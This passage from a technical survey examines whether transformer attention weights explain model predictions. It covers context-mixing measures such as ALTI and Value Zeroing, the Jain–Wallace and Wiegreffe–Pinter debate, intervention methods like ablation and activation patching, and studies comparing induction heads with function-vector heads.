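Newer methods keep rollout's multiplication of layer matrices but replace the attention weights with measured contributions. *GlobEnc* (2022) builds on the norms of Kobayashi and colleagues. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, object that a long vector may point away from the layer's output. Their method, ALTI, scores position $j$ by how close its vector $t_j$ lies to the output $y$ of the attention block:

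$$c_j \propto \max\!\big(0,\ \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - t_j \rVert_1\big),$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. The scores for each output position then sum to 1. A vector that opposes the output scores zero, so ALTI, like rollout, cannot show that a token pushed the result the other way.

Ferrando and colleagues deleted the tokens that each method ranked highest and measured how much the probability of BERT's predicted class fell on average. On short film reviews, it fell by 0.074 for rollout, 0.174 for GlobEnc and 0.317 for ALTI. Better estimates of mixing within each layer therefore greatly improved the result.

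Both methods omit the MLP's transformation. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* includes it with Value Zeroing, which sets one token's value vectors in a layer to zero. The queries and keys are left alone, so the attention weights stay the same. The score is the cosine distance between the layer's new output at a position and its original output. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", the word "pictures" determines that the missing verb is "do", so a good measure should give that word a high score at the masked position.

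For each layer of BERT, *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* compares the score on such cue words with how well a classifier can tell singular from plural at the masked position. The rank correlation across layers was 0.65 for Value Zeroing and 0.10 for raw attention. For norms it was 0.52, but it fell to 0.12 when the norms included the residual connection and layer normalisation. Including more components does not necessarily make a measure better, although a correlation over a dozen layers is imprecise.

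The paper also criticises the low mixing ratios reported by Kobayashi and colleagues. The residual connection in layer 8 preserves the vector that entered that layer, which is already a mixture. A ratio of 18.8% therefore means that one layer adds little new context, not that 81.2% of the vector belongs to the original token.

None of these measures is accurate enough to replace a test on the model's output. In the paper's experiments on fine-tuned BERT, the correlation between a token's score, aggregated over all layers, and the effect of blanking out that token was 0.31 for Value Zeroing, 0.19 for ALTI and −0.09 for GlobEnc.

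### A recent attempt that failed

Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (*LLMs Explain't*, 2026) tried to find how language models represent abstraction, for example by looking for heads that attend between "Labradoodle" and "dog". They abandoned the approach for two reasons. By the middle layers, the vector at a position had become much less similar to its token's original embedding. The attention maps also still looked linguistically structured after they shuffled the embeddings, swapped positions or added noise to the attention logits. They conclude that later layers can no longer be explained in terms of individual tokens.

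The evidence for such a broad conclusion is thin. The attention part of the paper reports no numbers or sample sizes and names only one model, BERT, in an illustration. The loss of similarity is also weak evidence by itself, because rotating a vector can reduce its similarity to the original to zero without losing any information. Brunner and colleagues found that direct comparison with BERT's input embeddings identified fewer and fewer tokens after layer 4, but the learned linear map still recovered 93% of tokens in the last layer.

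Scrambling the input is a useful control, since a pattern that survives it cannot be evidence of a relation between particular words. But a head that attends to the previous position should produce the same pattern on scrambled text, and that pattern would correctly describe what the head does. The mistake was to label positions with words before checking what those positions held. The results justify that check, but they don't show that every relation found in a deep layer is an artefact.

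### Feature groups in deep layers

In a deep layer, the attention mass on a feature is the mass on the positions where tokens with that feature entered the model. To estimate how much of the attended content came from those tokens, an analyst can combine the attention weights $a_j$ with a mixing matrix for the layers below:

$$\text{traced mass on feature } k = \sum_j a_j \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{group } k} R_{ji} ,$$

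where $R_{ji}$ is the estimated share of token $i$ in the vector at position $j$. Without any mixing, this is the ordinary attention mass. In the two-layer example, the ordinary mass on token 1 is 0, while the traced mass is 0.72 with the true shares and 0.45 with rollout's, so the choice of $R$ matters.

It is often better to choose different positions. In an induction circuit, the relevant position is one step after the matching token, because an earlier head has copied information about that token there. When the circuit is unknown, an analyst can train a classifier to read the feature from the vectors entering the layer, and group the positions where it succeeds on new prompts. The analyst should fix the group before looking at the attention weights, or the weights will determine which positions are chosen. If the feature has spread to most of the prompt, the group will contain most positions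 and have a high attention mass even when attention is uniform, so the correction for token counts is essential.

A classifier that reads the whole vector may still find content that the head never passes on. If the value matrix in layer 2 of the example removed $x_1$, the head would pass on only token 2's content, even though the position it attends to is 72% token 1. Training the classifier on the head's transformed values avoids this problem. Low attention mass in a deep layer is also ambiguous, because an earlier layer may already have copied the group's content to the query position, and the residual stream keeps it there without further attention.

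## Different attention patterns that give the same prediction

If a head could have attended to other tokens without changing the prediction, its attention weights are weaker evidence of which tokens the prediction required. The simplest case is two tokens with equal value vectors, such as two copies of one input in the one-layer model, because moving attention weight from one to the other doesn't change the head's output.

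Tokens with different values allow such changes too. The first worked example had three tokens with values 5, −3 and 1 and an output of 3.30. Other weights give the same output:

| Weight on token 1 (value 5) | Weight on token 2 (value −3) | Weight on token 3 (value 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 3.30 |
| 0.575 | 0 | 0.425 | 3.30 |
| 0.788 | 0.212 | 0 | 3.30 |

Token 3 can receive from 0% to 42% of the attention. Token 1 always receives more than half, because no weighted average of −3 and 1 comes near 3.30.

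### The null space of the value vectors

Brunner and colleagues work out how much freedom a trained head has. Suppose each attention weight $a_i$ changes by $\tilde a_i$. The head's output stays the same, and the new weights are still valid, if

$$\sum_i \tilde a_i f(x_i) = 0, \qquad \sum_i \tilde a_i = 0, \qquad a_i + \tilde a_i \ge 0,$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the transformed value of token $i$. Changes that satisfy the first condition form the null space. If value vectors have $d_v$ coordinates, the first condition amounts to at most $d_v$ equations, and the second adds one. A text of $n$ tokens therefore leaves at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions of change. In the table this is $3 - 1 - 1 = 1$. BERT's heads have $d_v = 64$, so a text of 128 tokens leaves at least 63.

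The third condition always permits a small change to the weights, because softmax weights are never exactly zero, but it limits how large the change can be. The limit is tightest when attention is concentrated. In the limiting case where one token has all the weight, different weights can give the same output only if that token's transformed value is a weighted average of the other tokens' transformed values. A distinctive value usually isn't such an average.

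Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that lies in the null space, and call the remainder effective attention. In BERT, it equals ordinary attention for texts shorter than 64 tokens, and the correlation between the two falls as texts get longer. Effective attention lacks the peak on separators that ordinary attention has in the middle layers, which is consistent with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that separators have short value vectors. But its entries can't be read as shares, because they can be negative or larger than 1, as *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) notes. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) argues that this makes them hard to interpret.

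Another objection, from *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021), is that alternative attention patterns should count only if the head's own query-key computation could produce them. This test is much stricter because, with the keys fixed, a BERT head can vary only the 64 numbers in its query vector, while keeping the output constant imposes up to 64 equations. In general, that leaves no continuous range of alternatives.

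### Jain and Wallace's search for alternatives

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, looked for alternative attention weights in trained text models. Their main model is a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. The tasks included classifying film reviews, news articles and hospital records, answering questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

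They first compared each word's attention weight with a gradient measure of how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. The mean rank correlation (Kendall's τ) ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes. At τ = 0.4, the two measures order about 70% of word pairs the same way. Attention had a similarly weak correlation with the effect of deleting each word in turn, although the deletion and gradient measures mostly agreed better with each other than with attention.

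Next they randomly shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times. In many texts the output hardly changed, even when one word had originally received a large weight. Finally, they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output probabilities by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between the weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.69. Many texts had alternative weights with a divergence close to that maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative ones emphasised "was", yet the model gave the review a score of 0.01 both times.

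For records of patients with diabetes, however, moving the attention did change the prediction, probably because a few words identify the condition almost by themselves.

In the other tasks, much of the freedom to change the attention weights exists because there are many more weights than outputs. A yes-or-no classifier reduces the averaged vector to one number, so for a film review of average length (179 words), there are 177 independent ways to change the weights without changing the output. The weak correlations with gradients have a different cause. In a recurrent network, as in a deep transformer layer, the vector at a word's position also contains information from other words. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately, the mean correlations rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

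They acknowledge that gradients are not a definitive measure of importance either, and that the attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the alternative weights they found.

### Changing a frozen model and training a new one

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) center their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, on that last concession. Jain and Wallace kept the trained model frozen and chose new attention weights separately for every text. A real model computes its attention weights for all texts with one set of parameters, learned together with the layers that use those weights. Finding alternatives for individual texts therefore doesn't show that any model would attend that way. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

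They ran four tests on recurrent classifiers:

1. They trained models with uniform attention, to find out whether the task needs attention at all.
2. They trained eight models from different random starting points, to see how much attention varies without any deliberate manipulation.
3. They fed the attention weights of a trained model into a simpler network (an MLP) that processes every word separately, to see whether the weights pick out informative words.
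4. They trained an adversary, a full model that imitates the original model's predictions while attending differently.

The adversary minimises

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\Vert\, \alpha_b),$$

where the first term is the distance between the two models' predictions, the second is the divergence between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards different attention. The table gives F1 scores, an accuracy measure whose maximum is 1. SST and IMDb are collections of film reviews.

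| Model | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Trained with uniform attention | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Best adversary with clearly different attention | 0.775 | 0.942 | 0.823 | 0.906 |
| MLP with uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| MLP with the original model's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| MLP with an adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

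Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded two news datasets because uniform attention lowered the score on them by less than 0.01, and alternative weights mean little when the task hardly needs attention. Changing only the random starting point of training also produced quite different attention for patients without diabetes, so the alternatives that Jain and Wallace found for those patients' records are less surprising.

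The adversarial models partly support Jain and Wallace, because complete models can match the original's accuracy with attention that diverges from the original's by an average of 0.41 to 0.51. But for the same change in predictions, the alternative attention patterns that the frozen-model search found for individual texts diverged considerably further, so that search exaggerates how freely attention can vary.

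Wiegreffe and Pinter interpret the MLP's poor results with adversarial weights as a sign that the original weights contain something meaningful. The results show that the original weights mark informative words, but they are weaker evidence about what each recurrent model used. An adversary can attend to "was" and still use information about "waste" from the vector at that position, whereas the MLP receives only the word "was". The adversaries in this test also had more extreme attention than those in the row of best adversaries, and the diabetes adversary's own F1 score had fallen to 0.690.

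A model can also be deliberately trained so that its attention weights hide which words it uses. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) describes work by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models to put little attention on chosen words while still relying on them.

### Removing attended positions

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) held attention to a lower standard. They asked only whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by their effect on the decision, regardless of which words those vectors represent. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and ran the classification layer again.

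Removing the position with the largest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one. But the difference was often tiny, even when the two weights differed by 0.4. In recurrent models that attend to whole sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class for 84% to 90% of texts. For 8% to 12%, the class changed only when the sentence with the largest weight was removed.

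The formula for removal explains why a large weight can matter so little. If $h$ is the layer's output, removing position $j$ changes it by

$$\frac{a_j}{1-a_j}\,(h - t_j),$$

where $t_j$ is the vector at that position. A heavily weighted sentence has no effect if its vector equals the average, as it roughly does when several sentences all indicate that a text is about sport.

Serrano and Smith then removed positions one by one until the predicted class changed. Following the order of the attention weights took fewer removals than a random order, so the weights are informative about importance in these models. Ranking positions by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight often took even fewer. In 10 of the 16 models whose vectors include context, the gradient ranking took fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the texts.

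### The case for saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova draw a practical conclusion. If a developer wants to know which input tokens mattered for a prediction, there are methods designed to answer that question. These input saliency methods follow the whole computation from the input to the output, whereas attention weights describe one step in the middle. One of them, gradient × input, scores token $i$ as

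$$\nabla_{x_i} f_c(x) \cdot x_i ,$$

where $x_i$ is the token's embedding and $f_c$ is the model's output for class $c$. It requires only one backward pass through the model. Other methods average gradients along a path from a neutral input, propagate relevance backwards layer by layer, or blank out tokens.

In the one-layer regression model, this choice makes little difference. The prediction is $\sum_i a_i y_i$ and the labels don't affect the weights, so the gradient with respect to label $y_i$ is the attention weight $a_i$. The gradient and the weight differ when other computation precedes or follows the attention.

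Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that saliency methods also have faults. Blanking out a word can produce an input unlike anything in the training data, some gradient methods give unreliable results, and scores for single tokens cannot show that two words mattered only in combination. Their argument also concerns only the use of attention to identify which input tokens a model relies on, and they consider attention's role inside a model a legitimate subject of research.

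### From classifiers to language models

The 2019 experiments mostly used recurrent classifiers with one attention layer, so their results may not carry over to transformers. Even among older models, the effect of changing attention weights depends on the task. Bastings and Filippova cite evidence that uniform weights substantially damage translation, while even random weights barely affect text classification.

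Language models have far more heads and longer inputs. With $d_v = 64$, a prompt of 1,000 tokens leaves each head at least 935 directions in which its attention weights could change without affecting its output. Whether attention predicts behaviour is a separate, empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. Dangal and Shakya, who also biased attention towards function words, measured how fast average attention falls with distance. In three models, a token 80 positions back received 82% to 92% less attention than one 5 positions back. The rate of decline did not predict how well a model picked the right name from four invented ones mentioned earlier in the text. However, they averaged over all heads and layers, which could hide a few heads that retrieve the name.

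By contrast, *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) scores tokens by how consistently they receive the largest attention weights across layers. It reports about the same faithfulness as more complex methods, with 22% less graphics memory and 30% less delay. Matching other methods does not show that any of them is accurate. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) summarises the dispute by calling attention a partial but valuable signal that needs causal testing.

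### Nested brackets

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove for one task that accurate transformers need not attend to the tokens that determine the answer. The task is to predict the next bracket in a bounded Dyck language, which consists of strings of correctly nested brackets of several types up to a maximum depth. For example, "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. A closing bracket has to match the most recent unmatched opening bracket, so a program would normally keep the unmatched brackets in a stack. An attention pattern is stack-like if it concentrates on the most recent unmatched bracket.

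Wen and colleagues analyse two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth. They prove that, under mild conditions, a model that predicts optimally at every length must satisfy a balance condition, and that suitable models satisfying it do predict optimally. The proof that balance is necessary goes as follows:

1. Insert $\beta$ copies of a matched pair, such as "()", into a sequence. The correct prediction stays the same.
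2. Before normalisation, the second layer's attention output becomes $v + \beta(u_{\text{open}} + u_{\text{close}})$, where $v$ comes from the other brackets and each $u$ is one bracket's exponentiated logit times its transformed value.
3. Layer normalisation rescales this vector to a fixed length. If $u_{\text{open}} + u_{\text{close}}$ is not zero, it dominates as $\beta$ grows, and the information about the unmatched brackets in $v$ disappears.
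4. The two contributions must therefore cancel.

Matched brackets can cancel without attention favouring the unmatched bracket, because cancellation restricts the attention weights only in relation to the values. If an opening bracket gets twice the weight of its partner, the partner's value must be twice as long and point the opposite way. The ratio between the two weights must also be the same whichever closing bracket is at the query position.

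A model can predict the correct closing bracket even with uniform attention. After "[()", it could give a quarter of its attention to a start token with value zero and a quarter to each bracket. If "(" and ")" have opposite values, only the value of "[" remains, and the MLP can predict "]". Half of the attention goes to brackets that don't affect the answer. For finite lengths and nearly optimal models, Wen and colleagues prove an approximate version in which the permitted imbalance shrinks in inverse proportion to the sequence length.

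In their experiments, ordinary training also found such solutions. They trained two-layer models with one head per layer on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets. All models predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly, but most attention patterns were not stack-like. Across 40 random starting points, the average squared difference between two models' patterns on a test sequence was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random patterns.

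These models had not fully learned the rule, since their accuracy was far from optimal on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets. Accuracy on these sequences was higher in models with better balance, a measure that combines attention with values. Adding a penalty for predictions that change when balanced brackets precede a sequence improved both balance and accuracy.

Attention can also look meaningful while contributing little. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer model to copy its input, which it did with over 96% accuracy. One layer attended to closing brackets, a pattern unrelated to copying. The model could copy the input through the residual connection instead.

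In the bracket result, each model's values suit its own attention pattern, whereas in the null-space argument the values stay fixed while the weights change. If a model relies on attention weights in a ratio of two to one, switching it to uniform attention would spoil the cancellation. Two accurate models can therefore have different attention patterns even though neither could use the other's without retraining.

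### When low loss forces concentration

In the one-layer regression model of Huang and colleagues, a single correct prediction doesn't determine the attention pattern. Suppose three features have labels 5, −3 and 1, and the query has the third feature. If the model puts half its attention on tokens with the first feature and half on tokens with the second, it predicts exactly 1, the correct answer, without attending to any tokens that match the query.

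That pattern fails as soon as the hidden function changes. The attention weights depend only on the inputs, so the same masses have to work for every set of labels. Each function imposes one equation on the masses, and $K$ functions with linearly independent labels determine all $K$ of them. Averaged over random functions, the half-and-half pattern has an expected squared error of 1.5, worse than always answering 0. In general, the error formula derived earlier gives

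$$\text{expected squared error} \ge (1-M)^2 ,$$

where $M$ is the mass on the query's feature. An error of 0.01 for that query therefore requires a mass of at least 0.9. The loss constrains only this mass, not the individual weights that make it up.

This conclusion depends on the fixed value matrix. Suppose training could also multiply the output by a number $\nu$. With $\nu = 2$, half of the mass on matching tokens and the rest spread evenly over the other $K-1$ features, the matching label enters with the correct coefficient of 1. The error from the other labels is

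$$2^2\,(K-1)\left(\frac{0.5}{K-1}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{K-1}.$$

With 101 features, this error is 0.01, which previously required a mass of at least 0.9. A second head whose output the model subtracts gives even more freedom, as the example with masses of 0.109 and 0.091 showed. The functions must also vary enough to distinguish the features, as the example with four features and paired labels showed.

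Restricting part of a model may narrow the range of attention patterns without determining which tokens the model attends to. When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer of their bracket models to one encoding of type and depth, the average difference between attention patterns fell from above 2 to 0.24. Other encodings and learning rates still produced visibly different patterns, and most were not stack-like.

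## Testing by intervention whether attended tokens and heads matter

In an intervention, an analyst changes one part of a model's computation and compares the new output with the original. The analyst can draw different conclusions depending on whether the change was to a prompt token, a connection between two positions, a whole head, or the content of a head's output.

### Removing a prompt token

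An analyst can delete a token, replace it with a neutral one, or mask it. Deletion shifts every later token to a new position, and a neutral replacement still has some content. Masking avoids both problems by setting the token's attention logit to minus infinity for every other position, in every head and layer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses masking to measure how much a language model's answer depends on each part of its prompt.

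All three methods measure a token's total effect on the answer, including the effect of any information that other positions copy from it. They don't show which heads carry that information.

A token can also matter even if removing it changes little. In the earlier 60-token example, six matching tokens share an attention mass of 0.95, so each has a weight of 0.158. Deleting one lowers the mass only to 0.94, because the other five take over nearly all of its weight. Deleting all six leaves only irrelevant labels. Testing the tokens one at a time would therefore make each one look unimportant, although together they supply the answer.

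Removing random subsets reduces this problem. Suppose either of two sentences is enough for a model to answer a question. Removing one at a time never changes the answer. But if the analyst removes each sentence with probability one half, the model always answers correctly when the first sentence is present and only half the time when it is missing. The measured effect of the first sentence is then 0.5 instead of 0. Cohen-Wang and colleagues choose what to remove this way.

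Large effects can also be misleading. Removing the label from one example in the prompt leaves an input with no answer, and this break in the format may hurt performance even if the model didn't need that particular label. Removing a comparable token elsewhere would show how much of the drop comes from disrupting the format.

### Blocking one attention edge

An attention edge connects the position that gathers information to one position it reads from, in a single head. An analyst blocks the edge by setting its attention logit to minus infinity. The token stays in the prompt, and other heads and positions can still read it, so the test measures only the effect of that edge.

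In the two-layer example from the section on rollout, the query position attends only to position 2 in the second layer, but 72% of what it receives from position 2 originally came from token 1. Blocking the second-layer edge from the query position to position 1 changes nothing, because that edge already has zero weight, but blocking the first-layer edge from position 2 to position 1 removes token 1's content from the second head's output. An analyst who tested only the edges from the query position would miss token 1's contribution.

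Blocking an edge before the softmax tests what the head would do if it could not attend to the token. The softmax redistributes the blocked weight to the remaining tokens, so blocking an edge to a sink may change the output greatly even if the sink itself contributed nothing. Setting the weight to zero after the softmax leaves the other weights unchanged, so it tests what the token itself contributes.

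Blocking a single attention edge to a token can also have a small effect because another head supplies the same information. Blocking the edges to that token in several heads at once would reveal this, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of heads.

### Ablating a head

To ablate a head, an analyst replaces its output with something uninformative. Zero ablation replaces it with a vector of zeros. If a head adds nearly the same vector on every prompt, later layers come to depend on that constant, and removing it gives them inputs unlike any in training. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many prompts. If one coordinate of the output is 3.1 on a prompt and 3.0 on average, zero ablation changes it by 3.1 and mean ablation by only 0.1, the part specific to that prompt.

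Whether mean ablation removes a head's information depends on which prompts are averaged. Suppose a head outputs +1 on every prompt that asks the model to capitalise a word and −1 on every prompt that asks it to translate one. Averaging over capitalisation prompts alone gives +1, so replacing the head's output on those prompts with the average leaves its information about the task intact. Averaging over equal numbers of both kinds of prompt gives 0, which removes that information.

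An analyst must also decide whether to recompute the attention patterns of later heads from the altered vectors or hold them at the values recorded before the ablation. The two choices can give opposite results for the same head. In Reddy's simplified induction circuit with eight item–label pairs, the correct label receives 0.999 of the query's attention when both heads work. If an analyst removes the previous-token head and lets the induction head recompute its attention, that weight falls to 0.059, the same as for every other token. If the induction head's pattern is held fixed, the head still attends to the correct label and copies it, so the previous-token head appears to have no effect. The difference between the two results measures the effect a head has by changing where later heads attend.

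This distinction affects one of the null results reported earlier. To test whether particular heads worsen a model's fit to human reading times, Aoyama and Wilcox zeroed one head's attention weights at a time while keeping the original attention of all the other heads. The test would therefore miss any effect a head has by redirecting a later head's attention.

Neither kind of ablation handles redundancy well. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two components perform the same function, removing only one has little effect, while removing both may have a large one. Self-repair can also hide a head's importance. A small effect therefore shows that the model can do without the head, but the intact model may still use it.

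### Patching in activations from another prompt

Activation patching runs a model on two prompts and copies an internal vector from one run into the other. It can test what information a head's output contains, whereas ablation tests whether the model depends on that output.

The function vector score used by Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, is an example. A function vector is a compact representation of a task that an analyst can extract from certain heads and add to the model's computation on another prompt. Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues discovered such vectors independently. For each head $a$ and task $t$, the score takes three steps:

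1. Average the head's output over prompts that demonstrate the task correctly. Call this average $\bar a^t$.
2. Shuffle the labels in each prompt, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, replace the head's output with $\bar a^t$, and record how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rises.

$$S_{\text{FV}} = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^t)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y] .$$

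A high score means that the head's average output carries information about the task that later layers can use. The score does not measure where the head attends, because the average replaces the whole output, so the head's attention to the shuffled prompt does not affect the result.

Patching a head into a damaged prompt tests whether the head is sufficient to restore the answer, while ablating it on an intact prompt tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can therefore disagree without either being wrong. If either of two heads is enough for a correct answer, patching in one restores the answer, but ablating one has no effect. If the model needs both heads, patching in one restores nothing, but ablating one destroys the answer.

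Patching can also help explain why a head attends where it does. An attention logit depends on both a query and a key, and the recorded weight doesn't show which is responsible. An analyst can replace only the vectors from which a head computes its keys and keep the query fixed. In an induction circuit, taking those vectors from a run without the previous-token head would remove the match between query and key, showing that the induction head's attention depends on the earlier head's output at the key positions.

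### Induction heads and function vector heads compared

Yin and Steinhardt used these tools to find out which heads models depend on for few-shot learning, which means answering a new question correctly after seeing a handful of examples in the prompt. They studied 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from the Pythia family, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. For every head they computed the induction score, averaged over 1,000 random sequences, and the function vector score, averaged over prompts with ten examples each.

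The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score were mostly different heads. Seven models had no overlap, and in the other five, 5–15% of the top induction heads were also top function vector heads. These figures are weak evidence for the smallest models, since 2% of Pythia-70M's 48 heads is a single head. But the two scores were related. In most models, the top function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, and the top induction heads ranked about as high by function vector score.

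Because of this relationship, an analyst who removes the 10% of heads with the highest induction scores is likely to remove many of the function vector heads too. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran each ablation twice. In the first version, they removed heads by score alone. In the second, they removed the heads with the highest induction scores except those in the top 2% by function vector score, and did the reverse for function vector heads.

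They removed 1% to 20% of heads by mean ablation and compared the result with removing the same number of random heads. To keep the choice of heads separate from the evaluation, they computed the function vector scores for this experiment on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, with 100 prompts per task.

In the first version, removing function vector heads did the most damage, especially in larger models, and removing induction heads did more than removing random ones. The effects of removing function vector heads and induction heads became more similar as more heads were removed, as expected if the two sets increasingly overlapped. In the second version, removing induction heads did almost no damage, and in models above 1 billion parameters it did about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still greatly reduced accuracy, even with the top induction heads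 left in place. Zero ablation and replacing a head's output with that of another random head led to the same conclusion.

In Pythia-70M, the two types of head had similar effects, so a study limited to small models could have reached a different conclusion.

The experiment is good evidence that a high induction score does not identify the heads on which few-shot accuracy depends in these larger models. The comparison between the two mechanisms is less even, because the function vector score selects heads by their effect on the answer in few-shot tasks, whereas the induction score selects them by their attention on random tokens. Evaluating on different tasks does not remove the function vector score's advantage. Part of the gap may only show that selecting heads by their effects finds more important heads than selecting them by their attention.

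The exclusion also does not show why heads that score high on both measures matter. Accuracy stays high when the second version leaves these heads intact, but they could contribute by matching tokens, by representing the task, or by doing both.

### The history of individual heads

In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt followed both scores through eight training checkpoints. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function vector scores had high induction scores early on, which then fell as their function vector scores rose. The researchers found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

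The induction scores of these heads declined during training, but by the end the heads belonged to the group whose removal harms few-shot accuracy most. An analyst who followed only the induction score might have concluded that they were becoming less useful.

Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. The first is that induction is a stepping stone that gives the model a simple way to use examples until the head replaces it with something more effective. The second is that these heads perform several functions at once, which spreads out their attention and lowers their induction scores even though induction continues. Yin and Steinhardt favour the first, partly because removing function vector heads that lack high induction scores still does substantial harm. However, some function vector heads never had high induction scores, so induction cannot be a necessary first stage for every head.

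Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time the induction heads appeared, long before function vector scores began to rise. Induction heads may therefore have mattered early in training even if the finished model can do without them, and ablating the finished model cannot rule this out. Suppressing induction during training would be a better test. Aoyama and Wilcox did this with a penalty, but they measured how much the model gained from a longer text rather than few-shot accuracy.

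### Why earlier ablations gave a different answer

Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are responsible for much of in-context learning, which they measured by how much a model's predictions improve with a longer text. Yin and Steinhardt, who call this improvement the token-loss difference, repeated their own controlled ablations on 10,000 texts to measure the effect on it.

The results for token-loss difference were nearly the reverse of those for few-shot accuracy. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads had more effect than removing function vector heads, although the gap narrowed in larger models. In models below 160 million parameters, neither ablation had much more effect than removing random heads.

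The two measures test different abilities. A long text repeats names and phrases, which an induction head can copy. In a few-shot prompt that asks the model to capitalise a new word, the answer may not have appeared before, so the model has to work out the task from the examples and apply it to the new word. The claim that induction heads drive in-context learning can therefore be roughly true under one definition and false under the other. Yin and Steinhardt consider this the main reason for the conflict with earlier work.

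The choice of measure does not explain every earlier result. Sabry and Belz (2025) recount in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* that Crosbie and Shutova removed a small fraction of the heads with the highest induction scores. This reduced the benefit of having examples in the prompt by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks, and also reduced it on language tasks. This is a few-shot measure, like the one Yin and Steinhardt used. Yin and Steinhardt attribute the result to a missing control. Their own ablation also reduced few-shot accuracy until they protected the top function vector heads.

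The type of task may also contribute. An abstract pattern task could require exactly the matching and copying that induction heads do, so these heads might matter there even with the control. An average over 19 language tasks could hide such a case. Running the controlled ablation on Crosbie and Shutova's pattern tasks would help settle this.

### Raising induction scores through the training data

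Sabry and Belz tested whether training data that encourages induction heads improves few-shot learning, as it should if these heads support it. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on natural text, and added short synthetic sequences for some of them. Some models received sequences of 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. Others received sequences with the second half reversed, or a random mixture of the two kinds. At the start of training, one of these sequences preceded half of the natural texts, and this proportion fell steadily to zero. All models of the same size received the same number of training updates.

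The synthetic sequences had little effect on standard few-shot benchmarks. At 1 billion parameters, for example, the average score was 24.3 with the mixture and 24.2 with natural text alone. On 19 simple function tasks, such as capitalising a word or giving the next item in a series, models trained with and without synthetic data performed similarly at the two smaller sizes, but at 1 billion parameters the model trained only on natural text was clearly better.

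Sabry and Belz say their training method reliably increases induction activity, but their measurements support this only for the smaller models. In those models, the method made induction heads appear in earlier layers and gave slightly more heads positive scores. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on natural text had 12 heads with positive scores among the top heads of each layer, compared with 6 in the model trained with repeated sequences. The natural-text model also had higher early peaks. The method's poor result at this size is therefore not evidence that higher induction scores fail to help.

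They then removed the top 2% of heads in each layer by induction score and measured the relative change on the function tasks. The second number in each cell is the change after removing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

| Training data | 0.13B parameters | 0.5B parameters | 1B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6% / +17.0% | −14.6% / −4.2% | −19.5% / −4.0% |
| With repeated sequences | −4.9% / +7.3% | −10.3% / +3.8% | −14.5% / −2.6% |
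| With reversed sequences | −5.3% / +5.3% | −8.3% / −1.2% | −12.9% / +0.7% |
| With a mixture | −19.2% / 0.0% | −12.5% / 0.0% | −8.7% / −4.0% |

At every model size, removing the top heads did the most harm to the model trained only on natural text. Sabry and Belz conclude that this model depends on a few induction heads, while the synthetic data produce more redundant ones. They argue that making a mechanism visible does not necessarily make the model depend on it.

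The general point is sound, but the table is weak evidence for comparing training methods. At 0.5 billion parameters, the drop in performance relative to random ablation is 10.4 percentage points with natural text, 12.5 with the mixture and 14.1 with repeated sequences, which reverses the order of the training methods. At 0.13 billion parameters, removing random heads improved the natural-text model by 17%, which suggests that the scores are very noisy.

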